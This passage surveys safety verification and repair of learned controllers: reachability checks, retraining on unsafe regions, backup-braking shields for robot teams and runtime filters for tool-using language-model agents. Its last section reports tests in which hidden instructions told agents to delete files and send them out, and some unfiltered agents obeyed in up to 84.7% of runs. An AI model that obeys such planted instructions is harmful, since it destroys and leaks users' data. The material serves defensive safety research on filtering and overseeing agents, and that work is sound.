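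An "unknown" verdict calls for more analysis, such as dividing the starting set into smaller pieces or searching for a real failure near the suspicious states, but this may not settle the question. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) simulated a learned controller for a car 1,000 times without a failure, but their reachability analysis found a possible one after three steps. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the suspicious regions, so the researchers could not tell whether the danger there was a rare failure or a result of the over-approximation. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

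### Narrowing the starts

The simplest response to a failed check is to exclude the unsafe starting positions. The original robots can collide when they start with a gap between 4 and 4.5, but not when the gap is between 4.5 and 5, so an operator who always starts them at least 4.5 apart does not need a new policy. This rules out half of the starting positions, and something has to enforce the limit at the start of every run, including after a fault or a manual restart.

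Some starting states lead to a crash under any policy, and Kresse and colleagues excluded these when they tested cruise controllers. Within the tested range, the starting states they used covered about 96% of the states from which braking could still prevent a crash.

### Retraining on the unsafe regions

If the excluded starts are needed, developers can change the policy. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, retrained networks on the regions in which they failed. Their method repeats four steps:

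1. Compute every region of inputs for which the network gives a forbidden output.
2. Use the corners of these regions as training examples. The network is linear within each region, so the outputs furthest from safety occur at corners.
3. If the network learned from examples, pair each corner with the nearest permitted output and add it to the training data. If it learned by reinforcement learning, start new practice runs at the corners and penalise forbidden actions.
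4. Compute the regions again, and stop when none remains and performance is acceptable.

The method was first tested on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn. They learned from a table of advice, not by reinforcement learning. Eleven violated at least one of three requirements. The method repaired all eleven, taking between 8 seconds and 18 minutes each, and their accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.3 percentage points.

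The other test used three reinforcement learning policies for landing a rocket, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. Each policy had to counteract tilts to the left and to the right. Yang and colleagues repaired each policy five times, and all 15 attempts succeeded within 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 cases and fell in four. They call the losses trivial, but the largest was 16.5%, and their stopping rule would have accepted a loss of 20%.

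Fixing the response to one tilt sometimes broke the response to the other, so the method has to check both requirements after every round. Both requirements concern a single network's response at each step, so the repairs do not show that the rocket lands safely or that the method would keep several agents apart.

### Why a repaired policy needs a new check

Correcting the action just before a collision may only postpone it. The original robots collide from gaps between 2 and 2.5, so suppose a developer limits each robot's step to 0.3 at those gaps. If the robots start 4.3 apart, the gap now shrinks to 2.3 and then 1.7, so they no longer collide on the second step. But at 1.7 each robot advances 0.7, and they collide on the third step, when the gap falls to 0.3. A two-step check of the new policies would miss this collision and pass for every start between 4 and 5.

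Retraining can also change a network's behaviour far from the region that needed repair, so developers have to alternate between repair and verification. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that this loop produces a safe policy if it ends and a verifier does the checking, but it is not guaranteed to end.

Kresse and colleagues avoid retraining by changing only selected decisions. Their controllers divide the states into cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. The repair program computes the reachable states forward until an action might lead to a failure, then looks for a better action in that cell. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for an action that lets the agent stay safe for one step longer. A solver then chooses one action per cell so that all the corrections work together, and the forward computation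 resumes. The program returns either a controller it has already verified or "unknown".

In the cruise control test, the program repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Given only the definition of a crash, the program took about 19 seconds and changed 12.6% of the controller's decisions. When it was also given the states that make a crash unavoidable, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Retraining with the same information also led to a proof, but it changed 97% of the decisions. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify the car that had passed 1,000 simulations.

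These were single controllers with few state variables, and their networks convert exactly into logic circuits, unlike standard ReLU networks. A team would also be harder to correct because each agent can react only to what it observes, so a correction for one joint state also applies in every other joint state that looks the same to that agent.

### A backup controller that brakes

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a backup controller that takes over during operation. ReBAR's online check could provide the warning that triggers the takeover. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) develops a version for teams called multi-agent model predictive shielding. The shield of El Mqirmi and colleagues also intervenes during operation, by blocking actions.

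Their backup controller brakes as hard as possible. A joint state is recoverable if all the agents could brake from there and come to rest without a collision. Once at rest, they can stay there, so every recoverable state leaves a way to remain safe forever. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates one step in which every agent follows its learned policy.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates all agents braking and notes which ones would not come safely to rest.
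3. If every agent would, the real agents carry out their learned actions.
4. Otherwise, it switches the agents it noted to the backup controller and repeats the test with this mixture. If the mixture stops changing but still fails, all agents brake.

The test has to be repeated because an agent that brakes may be hit by one behind it. Zhang and colleagues prove that agents starting in a recoverable state never collide. If the agents brake together in a recoverable state, they always reach another one, so the program always has at least one safe choice.

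The program runs the networks but does not analyse them, so it can handle much larger policies than the exact methods. In the experiments, each network had eight or ten layers of 128 units. The guarantee also covers any learned policy, so developers can retrain the agents without a new proof.

In the experiments, three or four agents trained by reinforcement learning had to reach their goals among three or four obstacles. With four agents and four obstacles, the unprotected agents stayed safe less than half the time. With the backup controller, every agent stayed safe in all 500 runs of each setting. Teams of three reached their goals almost as often as without protection, but teams of four did so much less often. A simpler shield, which brakes the whole team whenever one agent is at risk, was equally safe, but in many settings its agents reached their goals only about a tenth as often.

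This protection can reduce performance, as the two original robots show. They have no momentum, so braking means standing still. When they are 2.2 apart, their policies would reduce the gap to 0.2, so the program finds both at risk and stops them. The next step starts from the same positions, and they stay 2.2 apart forever. Moving only one robot would have left a safe gap of 1.2, after which both could move again. The program can't do this because it switches all endangered agents at once. Trying every combination would find this option, but the number of combinations doubles with each added agent.

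Zhang and colleagues count only collisions as unsafe, so robots that stop permanently still count as safe. Their proof also requires an exact model of the agents' motion and a central program with access to the whole joint state. Newer methods relax some of these conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the motion model from data and guarantees recovery with a stated probability, but only for a single agent. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each agent its own shield and reports that, in some settings, the agents had no collisions and still reached most of their targets.

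### Language-model agents on real computer systems

Verifying a policy by reachability analysis requires a transition model, a formally defined unsafe set and a small network. Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning that act on real computer systems meet none of these conditions. Nobody has a complete model of how a company's servers respond to every command. Whether deleting a file is a failure may depend on who approved the deletion. The networks have billions of parameters, while the policies in most of the exact analyses above have at most a few hundred units.

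Some researchers apply reachability ideas to a simplified record of what an agent does rather than to its network. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes states made of facts such as whether a user has logged in or private data has been exposed. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain over such states from recorded runs and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls too low. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses similar chains and reports that all the agents in its experiments eventually committed a violation if left unsupervised. A learned chain reflects the behavior of the recorded agents, so it may not be accurate for a replacement model.

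Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this problem by allowing for any agent at all. They place a filter between the agent and the computer that permits only certain actions in each state. From logs, they estimate where each action can lead, with a margin for error. If an action has too few records, they assume the worst of its possible outcomes. Let V₀ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. The highest possible probability of harm within k actions is then at most

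Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions and plausible probabilities p of Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum covers every state s′ that can follow s. Unsafe states keep the value 1. The program removes permissions until this limit is low enough at the starting state. The agent can always stop and hand over to a human, so a safe filter always exists, even if it permits nothing else.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a small simulated file system with runs of up to ten actions. They built the filter from 4,000 recorded runs of a scripted agent that never did anything harmful. It forbade 4.2% of the possible state-action pairs, and the calculated risk was 0. A second filter, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, also gave a calculated risk of 0. But it treated harmful actions as impossible because they never appeared in the recorded runs, so it forbade nothing, and a hostile agent caused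 harm every time.

They then put the first filter in front of the scripted agent and six versions of small language models with up to 7 billion parameters. About 30% of runs contained a hidden instruction to delete files and send them out. The seven agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of their runs without the filter, and in none of 1,050 runs with it. For the largest model at its most predictable setting, harm fell from 20.7% of runs to 0%, while its success rate stayed at 55.3%. One smaller model succeeded more often with the filter because it asked for the required confirmation after the filter blocked its first attempt.

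The guarantee depends on the chosen facts capturing everything in the agent's past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei can find violations of this assumption in the logs but cannot prove it holds. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as harm. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kapravelos and Xu, 2026) proposes deriving these definitions from a systematic hazard analysis and turning them into rules about data flows and sequences of tool calls.

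The experiments covered only one agent at a time. In the simulated file system, one kind of harm is deleting a file and then sending a message. If one agent deleted the file and another sent the message, filters that each recorded only their own agent's actions would miss the sequence. A filter for a team would have to track the agents' joint history, and the number of states would grow with every agent.
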